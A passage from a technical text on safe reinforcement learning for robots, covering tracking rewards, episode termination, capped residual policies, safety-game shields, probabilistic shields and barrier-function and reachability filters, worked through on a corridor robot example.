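where clip limits its first argument to the range from 0 to 1. The second term charges the policy whenever V fails to shrink at the rate λ. A funnel needs a proof of such a condition, whereas here the policy may break it at a price of at most five points per step. As a training signal it works well: on 200 simulated robots, it gave a lower tracking error than ten separate tracking terms of the same total weight, for each of the four kinds of reference that Olkin and colleagues tried. It proves nothing about the trained policy, and after training there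 is no reward left to lose.

### Ending the episode early

A designer can also stop a training episode as soon as the policy strays too far. If T is the first step at which d exceeds a limit d_max, the return becomes

R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀr_T

and the policy forfeits everything it could have earned later. This only deters straying if the rewards are positive. With the penalty −e² as the only reward, a robot could cut its losses by driving out of the permitted band as fast as possible. Even with positive rewards the deterrent is finite. If each step earns at most 1 point and γ is 0.99, leaving the band costs no more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so a sufficiently profitable and sufficiently rare departure still pays, as with a collision penalty.

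Peng and colleagues ended an episode when the character's torso or head touched the ground. This discouraged falls and kept early training data from consisting mostly of characters struggling on the floor. They also started episodes at random points in the recording. A character that starts halfway through a backflip can learn that landing earns reward before it learns to jump. Training often failed on kicks, spins and flips when episodes had a fixed starting pose and a fixed length.

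The limit can adapt to the policy's skill. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale race car on the track, without a simulator. An episode ended when the car left the track or its heading differed too much from the reference heading. Each completed lap widened the permitted difference, and each departure from the track narrowed it. After each episode, a conventional controller drove the car back to the racing line before the next one began.

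At run time there is no episode to end, and the policy may perform worse outside the band than if it had practised there. If every corridor training episode stops when the robot is 0.3 m from the reference, and a person later bumps the robot out to 0.4 m, the policy has to act in a state from which it has never had to recover.

### Showing the policy what comes next

A policy that sees only the current state cannot prepare for a bend in the reference. Designers can add the next H reference points to its input:

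u = π(x, p₁, p₂, …, p_H)

In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated race car that receives reference waypoints for the next five seconds, at 0.25 s intervals and in coordinates relative to the car. The input can be simpler when the reference hardly changes. Peng and colleagues supply only a phase, a number that runs from 0 to 1 over the recorded motion. Olkin and colleagues supply a phase and the commanded speed, so their robot does not have to store its reference library at run time.

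A policy that takes waypoints as input can be given a new reference after training, but nothing forces it to follow the waypoints, and it may follow the new reference less closely. Ju and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to laps by professional drivers and drew their training references from it. The car was on average 0.29 m from the reference on the laps used for the fit, and 0.46 m on 14 laps they had held back.

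### A budget for deviation

With a fixed weight on the tracking term, nobody knows in advance how far the policy will stray. Ju and colleagues instead set the required closeness and use the Lagrangian method to find the weight. They maximize expected progress along the track subject to

E[exp(−kd²)] ≥ C

where d is the distance to the nearest point of the reference, regardless of timing, and C is the required average. A weight α on the tracking term follows the rule

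α ← α + η(C − E[exp(−kd²)])

with a small step size η, so it falls again when the policy is closer than necessary. Their purpose is realism. Racing engineers want a simulated driver on which to test changes to the car, and one that gains time through manoeuvres no professional would attempt is useless to them.

The budget kept the average distance from the reference fairly steady across three tracks, at 0.29, 0.24 and 0.30 m. A policy with a fixed weight, tuned on the first track, averaged 0.45, 0.27 and 0.73 m. The fixed-weight policy was faster on the third track (69.32 s against 69.69 s), which suggests that the budget slowed the car there. The constrained policy was faster on the first track (66.23 s against 66.96 s), but that comparison does not isolate the budget because the constrained policy also earned rewards for its predicted future positions. When Ju and colleagues varied only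 the weighting, an automatic weight gave 66.16 s and 0.26 m, and a fixed weight of 1.6 gave 66.23 s and 0.27 m. They had chosen the fixed weight after seeing the automatic result, so the main benefit is that engineers do not have to search for a weight on each track.

Some room to deviate from the reference was useful. At two places on one lap, the human driver had lifted off the throttle before braking, and the policy gained time by staying on the throttle.

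A limit on the average deviation from the reference still allows large deviations. A car that is 0.2 m from the reference for 95% of the lap and 2 m from it for the rest has a mean offset of 0.29 m. Ju and colleagues write the constraint for every time step, but they adjust only one weight, which can enforce the limit only on average over all steps. The weight also stops changing when training ends, so nothing restores the required closeness if the tyres or the track then differ from the simulation.

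### A bounded correction

With a residual policy, the command is the tracking controller's output plus a learned correction δ:

u = u_track + δ, with |δ| ≤ r

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) uses a hand-designed controller for the part of the task that conventional feedback handles well, and leaves friction and contact between objects to the policy. It shows that the tracking error decays exponentially if the learned part is ignored, so the guarantee covers only the controller. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) points out that letting the policy retune the controller itself weakens the controller's guarantees further. An earlier attempt to preserve them allowed only linear corrections, which limited what the policy could achieve. A cap on the correction avoids this dilemma because it restricts only the size of the network's output and allows the network to have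 any form.

In the corridor, the correction enters the equation of motion in the same place as the disturbance:

e″ + 4e′ + 4e = w + δ

The right-hand side never exceeds 0.5 + r, so the earlier tube calculation applies with a larger disturbance. The half-width becomes

(0.5 + r)/4

and the feedback may command up to 1.27 × (0.5 + r) = 0.64 + 1.27r. The motors must deliver the correction as well, and in the worst case the policy first provokes the strongest possible feedback and then pushes in the same direction. The motors can always supply the total if

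0.64 + 2.27r ≤ 2

which allows r to be at most 0.60 m/s². The tube then widens from 0.125 m to 0.275 m. This holds for every policy, including an untrained network or one with a faulty camera, as long as the cap stays in the software at run time. A policy that has merely learned to make small corrections has no such bound.

A correction of 0.60 m/s² lets the policy more than cancel the effect of the steepest floor. If the policy learns to recognize a slope, it can bring the robot back to the centre line, whereas the controller alone would leave it up to 0.125 m to one side. The learned correction can improve normal driving, but it also more than doubles the deviation that the designers must allow for.

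The 0.60 m/s² figure also assumes that the reference needs no lateral acceleration of its own, because at that value the motors have none left for a manoeuvre. The 0.8 m shift around the trolley takes 1.53 s with the tracking controller alone. With r = 0.2 m/s², the tube is 0.175 m wide on each side and the planner has 0.91 m/s² left, so the shift takes 1.87 s. With r = 0.3 m/s², the tube reaches the wall.

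The calculation fails when the motors saturate. For r = 1 m/s², the formula still gives a half-width of 0.375 m, but the worst case needs 2.91 m/s² and the motors deliver only 2, so the robot no longer obeys the equation. Designers can partly avoid this problem by reducing the correction first whenever the sum of correction and feedback exceeds the motors' limit. Then only the feedback has to stay within the limit, and the condition 0.64 + 1.27r ≤ 2 permits a cap of 1.07 m/s² with a tube half-width of 0.39 m.

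The baseline controller must also come with a proof. The one in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) does, and the last layers of the correction network start at zero, so training begins with the certified controller. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to model predictive control for legged robots. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) also limits the correction, but adds it to a frozen learned policy. The cap then limits the change in the command, but it can't guarantee that the system stays within a tube around the reference unless the original policy already has a bound.

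### Residual policies on real machines

For a robot arm, the calculation is much less tidy. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, combined model predictive control with an observer that estimates disturbances, and trained a policy to cancel what the observer misses. With |x| for the size of the tracking error and V for the controller's optimal cost, they start from

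V(next) − V(now) ≤ −c|x|² + g|d|

where d is the part of the disturbance that remains uncancelled and c and g are constants. The first term is the controller's pull towards the reference. It grows with the error, so the policy can have more authority far from the reference than near it. If the error is to settle within a radius R, the cap is

|δ| ≤ (c/g)(|x|² − R²)

outside that radius and zero inside it.

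The resulting cap is too tight to be useful. With their values of c = 9.65, g = 2.02 and R = 0.05, an error of 0.1 allows the policy about 0.04 N·m, while the disturbances it should cancel reach the order of 1 N·m. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the cap by 3.5 and limit it to 3 N·m. By their own formula, the guaranteed radius then grows to

√(R² + 3g/c) = 0.79

which is about 16 times the original. The error combines joint angles in radians with joint speeds, so 0.79 could mean one joint 45 degrees away from its reference. Even this figure assumes that the observer misses no more than cR²/g = 0.012 N·m, far less than it missed in the experiments.

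The constants are also estimates. Kim and colleagues set c to the 10th percentile of values recorded in simulation, so in a tenth of the samples the pull was weaker than the proof requires. They state that the guarantee is conditional and that they assume a region where the conditions hold rather than computing it. In practice, the arm did much better than guaranteed. When they replaced the policy with one that pushed as hard as possible in the direction of the disturbance, the cap kept the error from growing as it did without a cap. On the real arm, the trained policy reduced the average error on a circular path from 25.7 to 18.5 mm over ten trials.

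Hildisch and colleagues cap a learned policy's corrections to an unproven baseline controller. The policy may change the steering angle by up to 0.15 rad, about a third of the controller's range, and may add up to 2 m/s to the speed, which is a large correction for a car with a top speed of around 6.5 m/s. In a bend taken at 4 m/s, an extra 2 m/s multiplies the lateral acceleration by 2.25.

Training took one battery charge, between 20 and 33 minutes. On one track, the best lap fell from 10.41 to 9.26 s with high-grip tyres and from 12.93 to 12.23 s with slippery ones. On a second track, it fell from 8.55 to 7.57 s. The researchers trained three policies for each of these three conditions and let each policy drive until it had completed 20 clean laps. The nine policies left the track nine times in total, mostly by slightly cutting a corner. The baseline never left it, although it drove fewer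 laps. When the three policies from the first track drove on the second, with the same cap on the correction and no further training, two became so unstable that the researchers had to stop the test.

### What a poor reference costs

Human recordings make poor references for a robot. The robot's limbs have different masses from a person's, and no recorded stride ends exactly as it began, so the robot cannot repeat it indefinitely. Olkin and colleagues took one stride from a recording of a fast run and searched for the closest motion that obeys the robot's dynamics, keeps the foot from slipping and repeats exactly. They then gradually shortened the step to produce a library of gaits with speeds from 3.6 down to 1.2 m/s. Each gait took seconds or minutes to compute.

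They compared this library with the single recording, adapted only to the robot's proportions. The table gives the average forward-speed error (m/s) for policies trained with the same ten tracking terms and the same additional reward for matching the commanded speed.

| Commanded speed | Error with library | Error with single recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 2.28 |
| 2.0 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| 2.6 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
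| 3.2 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

In the last column, the commanded speed and the error add up to about 3.7 m/s in every row, probably because the robot ran at roughly the speed of the recording whatever the command. Tripling the reward for the correct speed reduced the error at a command of 2.0 m/s to 0.60 m/s, still more than twice the error with the library. With the policy that used the library and the Lyapunov reward, a real Unitree G1 robot reached 3.3 m/s on a treadmill and ran more than 250 m outdoors without a break.

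The results of Peng and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a scale where 1 is perfect imitation, their simulated human scored 0.75 on a spinning kick, while a simulated Atlas robot with almost four times the mass scored 0.48 on the same kick. Both scored 0.99 on walking, which is much less demanding.

A policy that only corrects a baseline depends on it even more. After one battery charge with each baseline, Hildisch and colleagues' car lapped in 9.26 s with the best one, 9.81 s with a simpler pursuit controller and 10.88 s with a controller that steers towards gaps in the laser scan. The baselines alone ranked in the same order. In the corridor, a correction of 0.60 m/s² can hold the robot at most 0.60/4 = 0.15 m from its reference, so if the reference runs into the trolley, training cannot get the robot the 0.8 m it needs to pass.

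## Building a shield from a finite model

Capping a residual policy works only because a proven tracking controller supplies most of the control input. A shield doesn't need such a controller, but it does need a control-invariant set. If the machine can be modeled with finitely many states and actions, a computer can find one by exhaustive search. Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in temporal logic and describe the environment with a finite model. They then solve a game that combines the two and allow only actions that keep the game winnable.

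### From a rule to a game

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A policy trained to save energy opens and closes the inlet valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Linear temporal logic expresses such rules with operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), and half of the valve rule is

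G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The method requires a safety rule, which means that any violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. For example, a rule might require that when an open valve closes, it stays closed for at least three steps. "The tank will be full at some point" is not a safety rule, because a tank that has not filled yet may still fill later.

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton needs six states to track the valve's setting and how long the valve has kept it. The designer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which lists everything the environment might do. It rounds the tank's level to whole litres, which gives 100 states, and includes every change in level that the flow rates allow. It does not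 model energy use, which the policy has to learn.

Together the two automata form a safety game with 6 × 100 + 2 = 602 states. The controller chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses the next level. One of the two extra states represents a broken rule. The other represents runs in which the tank does something the abstraction rules out, and these count as wins for the controller. The shield therefore guarantees safety only if the abstraction is correct.

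The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The tank's shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain.

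### Solving the game in the corridor

To find the winning region, the software starts with all states that break no rule and repeatedly removes those from which the controller cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = all states that break no rule
Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ with an action after which every possible next state is in Wᵢ

The algorithm stops when a round removes no states, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set of the model. For continuous states, a barrier function describes such a set with a formula instead of a list.

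A coarse grid shows the procedure on the corridor robot. Divide the corridor's width into five cells of 0.4 m and let p, from −2 to 2, be the robot's cell. The lateral speed v also runs from −2 to 2, in cells per step, and the action a is −1, 0 or 1. With a prime for the next step,

v' = v + a
p' = p + v'

With steps of about 0.45 s, an action of 1 corresponds to the motors' full acceleration of 2 m/s², and a speed of 2 corresponds to about 1.8 m/s. The robot hits a wall if p leaves its range, and the model excludes actions that would take v out of its range.

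All 25 states are inside the corridor. The first round removes (2, 2), because even full braking leaves a speed of 1 and takes the robot to cell 3, outside the corridor. It also removes the mirror image (−2, −2). The second round removes nothing, because every state that can lead to one of these two has another action that leads to a remaining state. The winning region therefore has 23 states.

At (0, 1) the shield blocks the action +1. The robot would arrive at (2, 2), still clear of the wall, but could no longer stop in time. The 23 winning states have 61 available actions in total, and the shield blocks 14. Ten of these would drive the robot into a wall at the next step. A shield that checked only one step ahead would allow the other four, which lead to (2, 2) or (−2, −2).

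This grid would not protect the real robot. The state (1, 2) is in the winning region, but it corresponds to a robot 0.4 m from the centre line and moving towards the wall at 1.8 m/s. Such a robot needs 0.81 m to stop, even without a disturbance, so it hits the wall at 1 m. The error comes from the formula for p', which moves the robot at its new speed for the whole step although the real robot slows down gradually. A sound abstraction must list, for every cell and action, every cell that the real robot could reach from anywhere in that cell under any allowed disturbance. The extra possibilities shrink the winning region, and would shrink it a lot on a grid this coarse.

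### Before or after the choice

At (0, 1), a shield placed before the policy (a pre-shield) allows only −1 and 0. If the policy selects +1, a shield placed after it (a post-shield) substitutes one of these two, but the basic construction does not specify which. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the policy output a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

Pre-shields and post-shields use the same winning region, so they give the same guarantee. A post-shield is easier to add to a finished policy, which needs no input indicating that a shield is present. A pre-shield needs a policy that can accept a changing list of options. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert each kind into the other. A pre-shield made from a post-shield lists the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting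 a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for choosing a replacement when the policy picks an action that isn't on the list.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could force a violation after that action. The real environment may never force that violation, so the shield can still block harmless actions.

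The researchers tested the method in simulation on two grid worlds, a car driving round a block, the water tank and a small version of Pac-Man. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds. The car's world measures 480 by 480 pixels, but its shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. With the shield, the car never crashed, whereas an unshielded learner was still crashing when the experiment ended after about 150 episodes. The shielded Pac-Man cleared the maze from the first episode. Shielded learners also tended to learn faster. The researchers had an exact model for the grid worlds, so these results confirm that the construction works but do not show how hard it is to find a sound abstraction of a real machine.

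### A robot that sometimes ignores commands

Suppose the corridor robot occasionally drops a command and keeps its speed for that step. Every action then has two possible outcomes, and the safety game requires both to be safe. The game puts no limit on the number of dropped commands, so a robot with any lateral speed might coast into the wall. The iteration removes 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2 states in successive rounds, leaving only the five stationary states. In these the shield allows only the action 0, so the robot is safe but can never move sideways, even to get round the parked trolley.

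If each command independently fails with probability 10%, the designer can calculate risks instead. The table gives the probability that the robot will ever hit a wall if it brakes as well as possible from now on. The values for negative speeds are the mirror image.

| Speed | p = −2 | p = −1 | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| v = 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
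| v = 2 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.9% | 19% | 100% |

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, build a shield from such risks. Let val(a) be the lowest achievable risk after action a. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest value of val over all actions

for a constant δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the policy is never left without a choice, even in a state where everything is dangerous. The values sit in a look-up table, and operators can change δ during a run.

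In the corridor, a relative rule can block a low-risk action and allow a certain collision. For a robot at rest on the centre line, the action 0 carries no risk, while +1 leads to (1, 1) with 90% probability and carries a risk of 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%. No positive δ makes δ × 0.9% less than or equal to zero, so the shield still freezes the robot. For a robot at (2, 1), braking carries a risk of 10% and coasting hits the wall for certain. With δ = 0.05, the rule allows coasting because 0.05 × 100% = 5%, which is less than 10%.

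Limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio solves both problems, and Heck and colleagues include an additive shield of this kind in their experiments. If an action may add at most one percentage point to the lowest achievable risk, the robot at rest may accelerate and the robot at (2, 1) must brake. But the limit applies to each decision separately. A robot that makes the same move from the centre line a hundred times has a 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ = 60% chance of hitting the wall at least once, even though each move is within the limit, and this doesn't count the risk on the return trips.

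Jansen and colleagues claim only to guide the policy towards safety. In their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse service robots, shielded learning reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Heck and colleagues show that shields of this type place no limit on the total risk, and prove that any shield that does must also block some policies that respect the limit. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a switch that always causes an accident when pressed, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that presses the switch only in the first room is within the limit, and so is one that presses it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies must permit the switch in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always presses the switch and always causes an accident.

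The shield observes only one room, but the risk limit covers both. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible in the room it did not enter. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, this shield allowed only what a worst-case shield would allow. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behavior in the other room, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The most useful of their constructions gradually extends the set of permitted histories, either from a log or during operation, and checks that the total risk stays within the limit. It allowed much more than the pessimistic shield and kept the guarantee, though it may need many recorded histories.

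### Budgets and unknown probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the total risk with a violation budget. The policy starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk. With each action, it must also assign a budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least that state's lowest achievable risk, and the expected next budget must not exceed the current one. These rules keep the total probability of a violation within the initial budget. In the two-room example, the policy must assign the budgets before it enters either room. It can assign 100% to one room and 0% to the other, but not 100% to both. Unlike the shields in Heck and colleagues' proof, this one requires the policy to reveal what it would do in the other room.

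In the corridor, a budget of 1% allows one move from the centre line to the next cell and one move back. The remaining budget is too small for another such move.

Engineers also have to estimate the probability of a dropped command. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with a confidence interval and compute the shield for the worst values in the intervals. Suppose an engineer tests every command 100 times in every state, and each command fails 10 times in each state. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 5% to 18%. In the worst case, acceleration succeeds 95% of the time and braking fails 18% of the time, so the risk of the move from the centre line is 0.95 × 0.18² ≈ 3%. With 1,000 tests and 100 failures, the interval narrows to 8–12% and the risk falls to 1.3%. If the true failure rate is 10%, the actual risk is 0.9%, so with a budget of 1% both shields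 forbid an acceptable move. The intervals have to be wider still if the 95% confidence is to cover all of them jointly.

Sampling cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the engineer must know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

In experiments with three simulated tasks, shields built from the average estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, but rewards were lower when there were few samples, and in one case there were too few to build a robust shield. The support for the robust shield's guarantee is mainly the proof, because each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, and a policy with a 1% violation rate would complete 45 episodes without a violation 64% of the time.

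### When the sensors do not show the whole state

All these shields require the current state as input. If the sensors don't fully determine it, the shield can track the belief support, the set of all states compatible with the observations so far. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses shields that allow an action only if it is safe in every state in this set.

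The game has to run over sets of states, because checking each state in a set separately is not enough. In the original grid, without dropped commands, a robot at (2, 1) must choose −1 and a robot at (−2, −1) must choose +1. Both states are winning, but a robot that cannot tell which one it is in has no safe action. The grid's 25 states form more than 33 million non-empty sets. Most of them never occur, but the number of possible belief supports still grows exponentially with the number of observations that look alike. The paper computes the shield from smaller, connected sub-shields, each with a limit on the size of the sets. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the related case of several agents that each observe only part of the situation.

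*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses "probabilistic shield" in a different sense. Its shield uses noisy sensor readings to reweight the policy's action probabilities, instead of dividing actions into allowed and blocked ones. This suits uncertain readings, such as an 80% probability that a camera image shows an obstacle, but a dangerous action can still have a small probability of being chosen.

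### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A robot that avoids the wall may still brake so hard that it drops its load. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend safety games to limits on speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and higher derivatives. On a grid these are differences between successive positions. Speed needs the last two positions, acceleration three and jerk four:

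jerk = pₜ − 3pₜ₋₁ + 3pₜ₋₂ − pₜ₋₃

for a time step of 1. A limit on the k-th derivative therefore concerns k + 1 positions in a row. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield which remembers k positions is always sufficient, because the candidate next position completes the sequence, and that in some games fewer are not enough.

Suppose the corridor robot may change its acceleration by at most 1 per step, so it cannot switch directly from +1 to −1. A robot that reaches (2, 1) by coasting can brake and stop beside the wall, but one that gets there by accelerating can only reduce its acceleration to 0 at the next step, so it hits the wall. The shield therefore has to track the last acceleration, which triples the number of states to 75. It must also stop a stationary robot at p = 1 from accelerating towards the wall, which was safe before because the robot could brake at the next step.

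### State explosion

Every refinement so far enlarges the model. As with FaSTrack's grid, each additional variable multiplies the number of states. A second robot in the corridor raises the number of states from 25 to 625, and a third raises it to 15,625. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to using safety games on real machines.

The usual way to keep the model small is to leave out everything that does not affect safety. In Jansen and colleagues' warehouse example, a robot earns rewards for visiting machines that need inspection. A model that records which of 40 machines still need a visit is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as large as one that does not. This record does not affect collisions, so they compute the shield without it and leave the rewards to the learner. The resulting models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. They also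 learn how the other vehicles behave by observing them in small arenas and reuse that behaviour in larger ones, so the shield's risk estimates depend on the vehicles behaving the same way in both.

The model cannot leave out additional variables that the safety rule depends on, as with a limit on jerk. For a limit on the k-th derivative, the computing time of Cano and colleagues' basic algorithm grows as |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. One of their test cases is a car on a grid of about 57,000 positions with limits on the first four derivatives. There are about 10¹⁹ sequences of four positions, but the car can drive only a tiny fraction of them.

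They therefore solve the limits in order and discard every sequence that already breaks a lower one, so a car going too fast to avoid the wall is never checked for jerk. In this test case, the speed and acceleration limits removed about 90% of the candidates before the jerk step. The computation took 19 s on a laptop, compared with 48 s for a version that handled all limits at once. The standard construction exceeded the 60 s time limit. On a slightly larger grid, only the step-by-step method finished, in 24 s. When the car had a higher top speed and looser limits on that grid, the lower limits removed almost nothing and all three methods ran out of time.

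## Building a shield for continuous motion

A safety game needs a finite list of states and actions, but the corridor robot's offset, speed and acceleration vary continuously. A coarse grid may permit collisions, as the 0.4 m cells did, and a fine one soon becomes too large. Control engineers have developed shields that work directly with the equations of motion. The four main types are barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, predictive safety filters and model predictive shielding. They all check whether the machine could still be brought to safety after the next action, but they differ in how they check and in which command replaces a rejected action.

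### The stopping-distance test

The corridor robot can count on 1.5 m/s² of braking against the worst floor. Moving left at speed v, it stops within v²/3 metres, so it can avoid the left wall if

e + v²/3 ≤ 1

The mirror image of this condition covers the right wall. Together the two describe the robot's largest control-invariant set.

Suppose the robot is at e = 0.6 m and moving left at v = 1 m/s. The sum is 0.93 m, which leaves 7 cm to spare. The policy outputs +2 m/s² for one control step of 0.1 s. If the floor also pushes left, the robot accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and ends the step at 0.71 m with a speed of 1.25 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 0.52 m, so the robot would need 1.23 m, but the wall is at 1 m. The shield has to reject the command, although the robot would still be 29 cm from the wall at the end of the step.

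The largest command it could allow is the one that uses up the spare distance exactly. With a = u + 0.5 for the worst-case acceleration, the condition is

0.7 + 0.005a + (1 + 0.1a)²/3 = 1

which gives a = −0.48 and u ≈ −0.98 m/s². The robot must already brake at about half strength.

### Barrier functions and the smallest change

A barrier function h is non-negative on a control-invariant set and negative outside it. The shield limits how fast h may fall:

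dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Near the edge of the set h is small and may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If h starts positive, it never drops below h(0)·exp(−αt) and so never becomes negative.

The usual method assumes that the equations of motion have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, as they do for most vehicles and robots. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·(f + gu), where ∇h is the gradient of h, and this is linear in the action u. The shield looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's:

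minimize |u − u_policy|²
subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh and the motors' limits

This is a quadratic program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle quickly. It has one variable per action component, and with a single component the solution is the policy's command, clipped at a bound. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines safety conditions of this kind with performance objectives in a single program, mainly for use in cars.

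In the corridor, the stopping distance supplies the barrier function for the left wall, h = 1 − e − v²/3. For a robot moving left with the floor pushing the same way, the condition becomes

u ≤ −2 + 1.5αh/v

In the example, h is 0.067, so the robot must brake at 1.0 m/s² or more if α = 10 per second, and at 1.9 m/s² or more if α = 1. A smaller α makes the shield act earlier. With α = 1, a robot on the centre line moving at 1 m/s must already brake at 1 m/s² or more, whereas α = 10 does not restrict it there.

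The program always has a solution in this example, because full braking meets the bound whenever h ≥ 0. The condition keeps h from becoming negative, so full braking will also meet the bound at the next step.

This argument depends on the choice of h. A designer might try the distance to the wall, h = 1 − e, but its rate of change is −v, which the present acceleration does not affect. The standard remedy, a high-order barrier function, applies the same kind of limit twice, with constants α₁ and α₂. For the robot this gives

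u ≤ −0.5 − (α₁ + α₂)v + α₁α₂(1 − e)

With α₁ = α₂ = 3, the robot in the example would have to brake at 2.9 m/s², which its motors cannot do. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the robot can still stop in time. Raising α₂ to 10 lowers the required braking to 1.5 m/s², but if the robot brakes at that rate on the worst floor, the required braking rises to 3.05 m/s² a tenth of a second later.

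Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems with straight-line limits, they give tests that show where the program has a solution, how large the last constant must be, and when no value of it will help. They illustrate the tests on a double integrator, which has the same dynamics as the corridor robot, and on an aircraft.

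The barrier condition also assumes continuous correction, while a digital controller holds each command for a whole step. At e = 0.95 m and v = 0.1 m/s, the condition with α = 10 allows the full acceleration of +2 m/s². If the robot holds that command for 0.1 s while the floor pushes the same way, e could then reach 1.013 m even under full braking. With α = 1, the shield would have required braking at 1.3 m/s² instead. The designer therefore needs a fast enough controller, a smaller α or an extra margin.

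### Switching at the edge of the reachable set

For the corridor robot, school physics supplied the barrier function. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one for more complicated machines. Like FaSTrack, it treats control as a game against the worst disturbance. Let V(x) be the smallest distance to a wall that will occur from state x onwards if the controller plays to keep it large and the disturbance to make it small:

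V(x) = max over controller, min over disturbance, of the smallest distance over time

The safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0. It is the largest possible, because the worst disturbance forces a collision from any state outside it. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes the computation, which starts from the limits at a final time and works backwards until the values stop changing. For a robot moving towards the left wall, the result is again V = 1 − e − v²/3.

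The shield then follows a switching rule:

u = u_policy if V(x) > 0
u = u_safe if V(x) = 0

Here u_safe is the command that does the most to raise V under the worst disturbance. In the corridor, that command is full braking. At the edge of the safe set, it keeps V from falling, so the next state is still in the safe set and also has a safe command.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls this law least restrictive because it does not change the policy's actions anywhere inside the set. At run time, the controller only has to look up V and u_safe in a table. The table is hard to compute and has the same size limits as FaSTrack's.

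The rule, taken literally, would let the robot in the example accelerate, because V is still 0.067. If the floor also pushes left, V reaches zero after 24 ms. A controller that checks every millisecond would switch to full braking at about that moment and needs only a small margin for the delay. One that checks every 100 ms would switch too late, so it must evaluate V at the worst state the robot could reach by the end of the step.

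Fisac and Akametalu (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used a rule of this kind on a real quadrotor. Although their safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass, it learned a suitable controller by RL without crashing, and it retreated when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in flight. Their rule also intervenes when new measurements reduce confidence in the model.

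The drawback is that the switch is abrupt. *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) warns that sudden changes of command can have unexpected physical effects, and that a learner without information about the unsafe region may keep trying to enter it. When V is zero and the corridor robot is moving towards the wall, −2 m/s² is the only safe command, so a smoother shield has to intervene earlier, as the barrier condition does.

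### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid computing the whole safe set in advance. Their predictive safety filter uses model predictive control to look for a safe plan from the present state each time the policy proposes an action. In its basic form, without disturbances, the problem is

minimize |u₀ − u_policy|²
subject to xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits, and x_N in a terminal set

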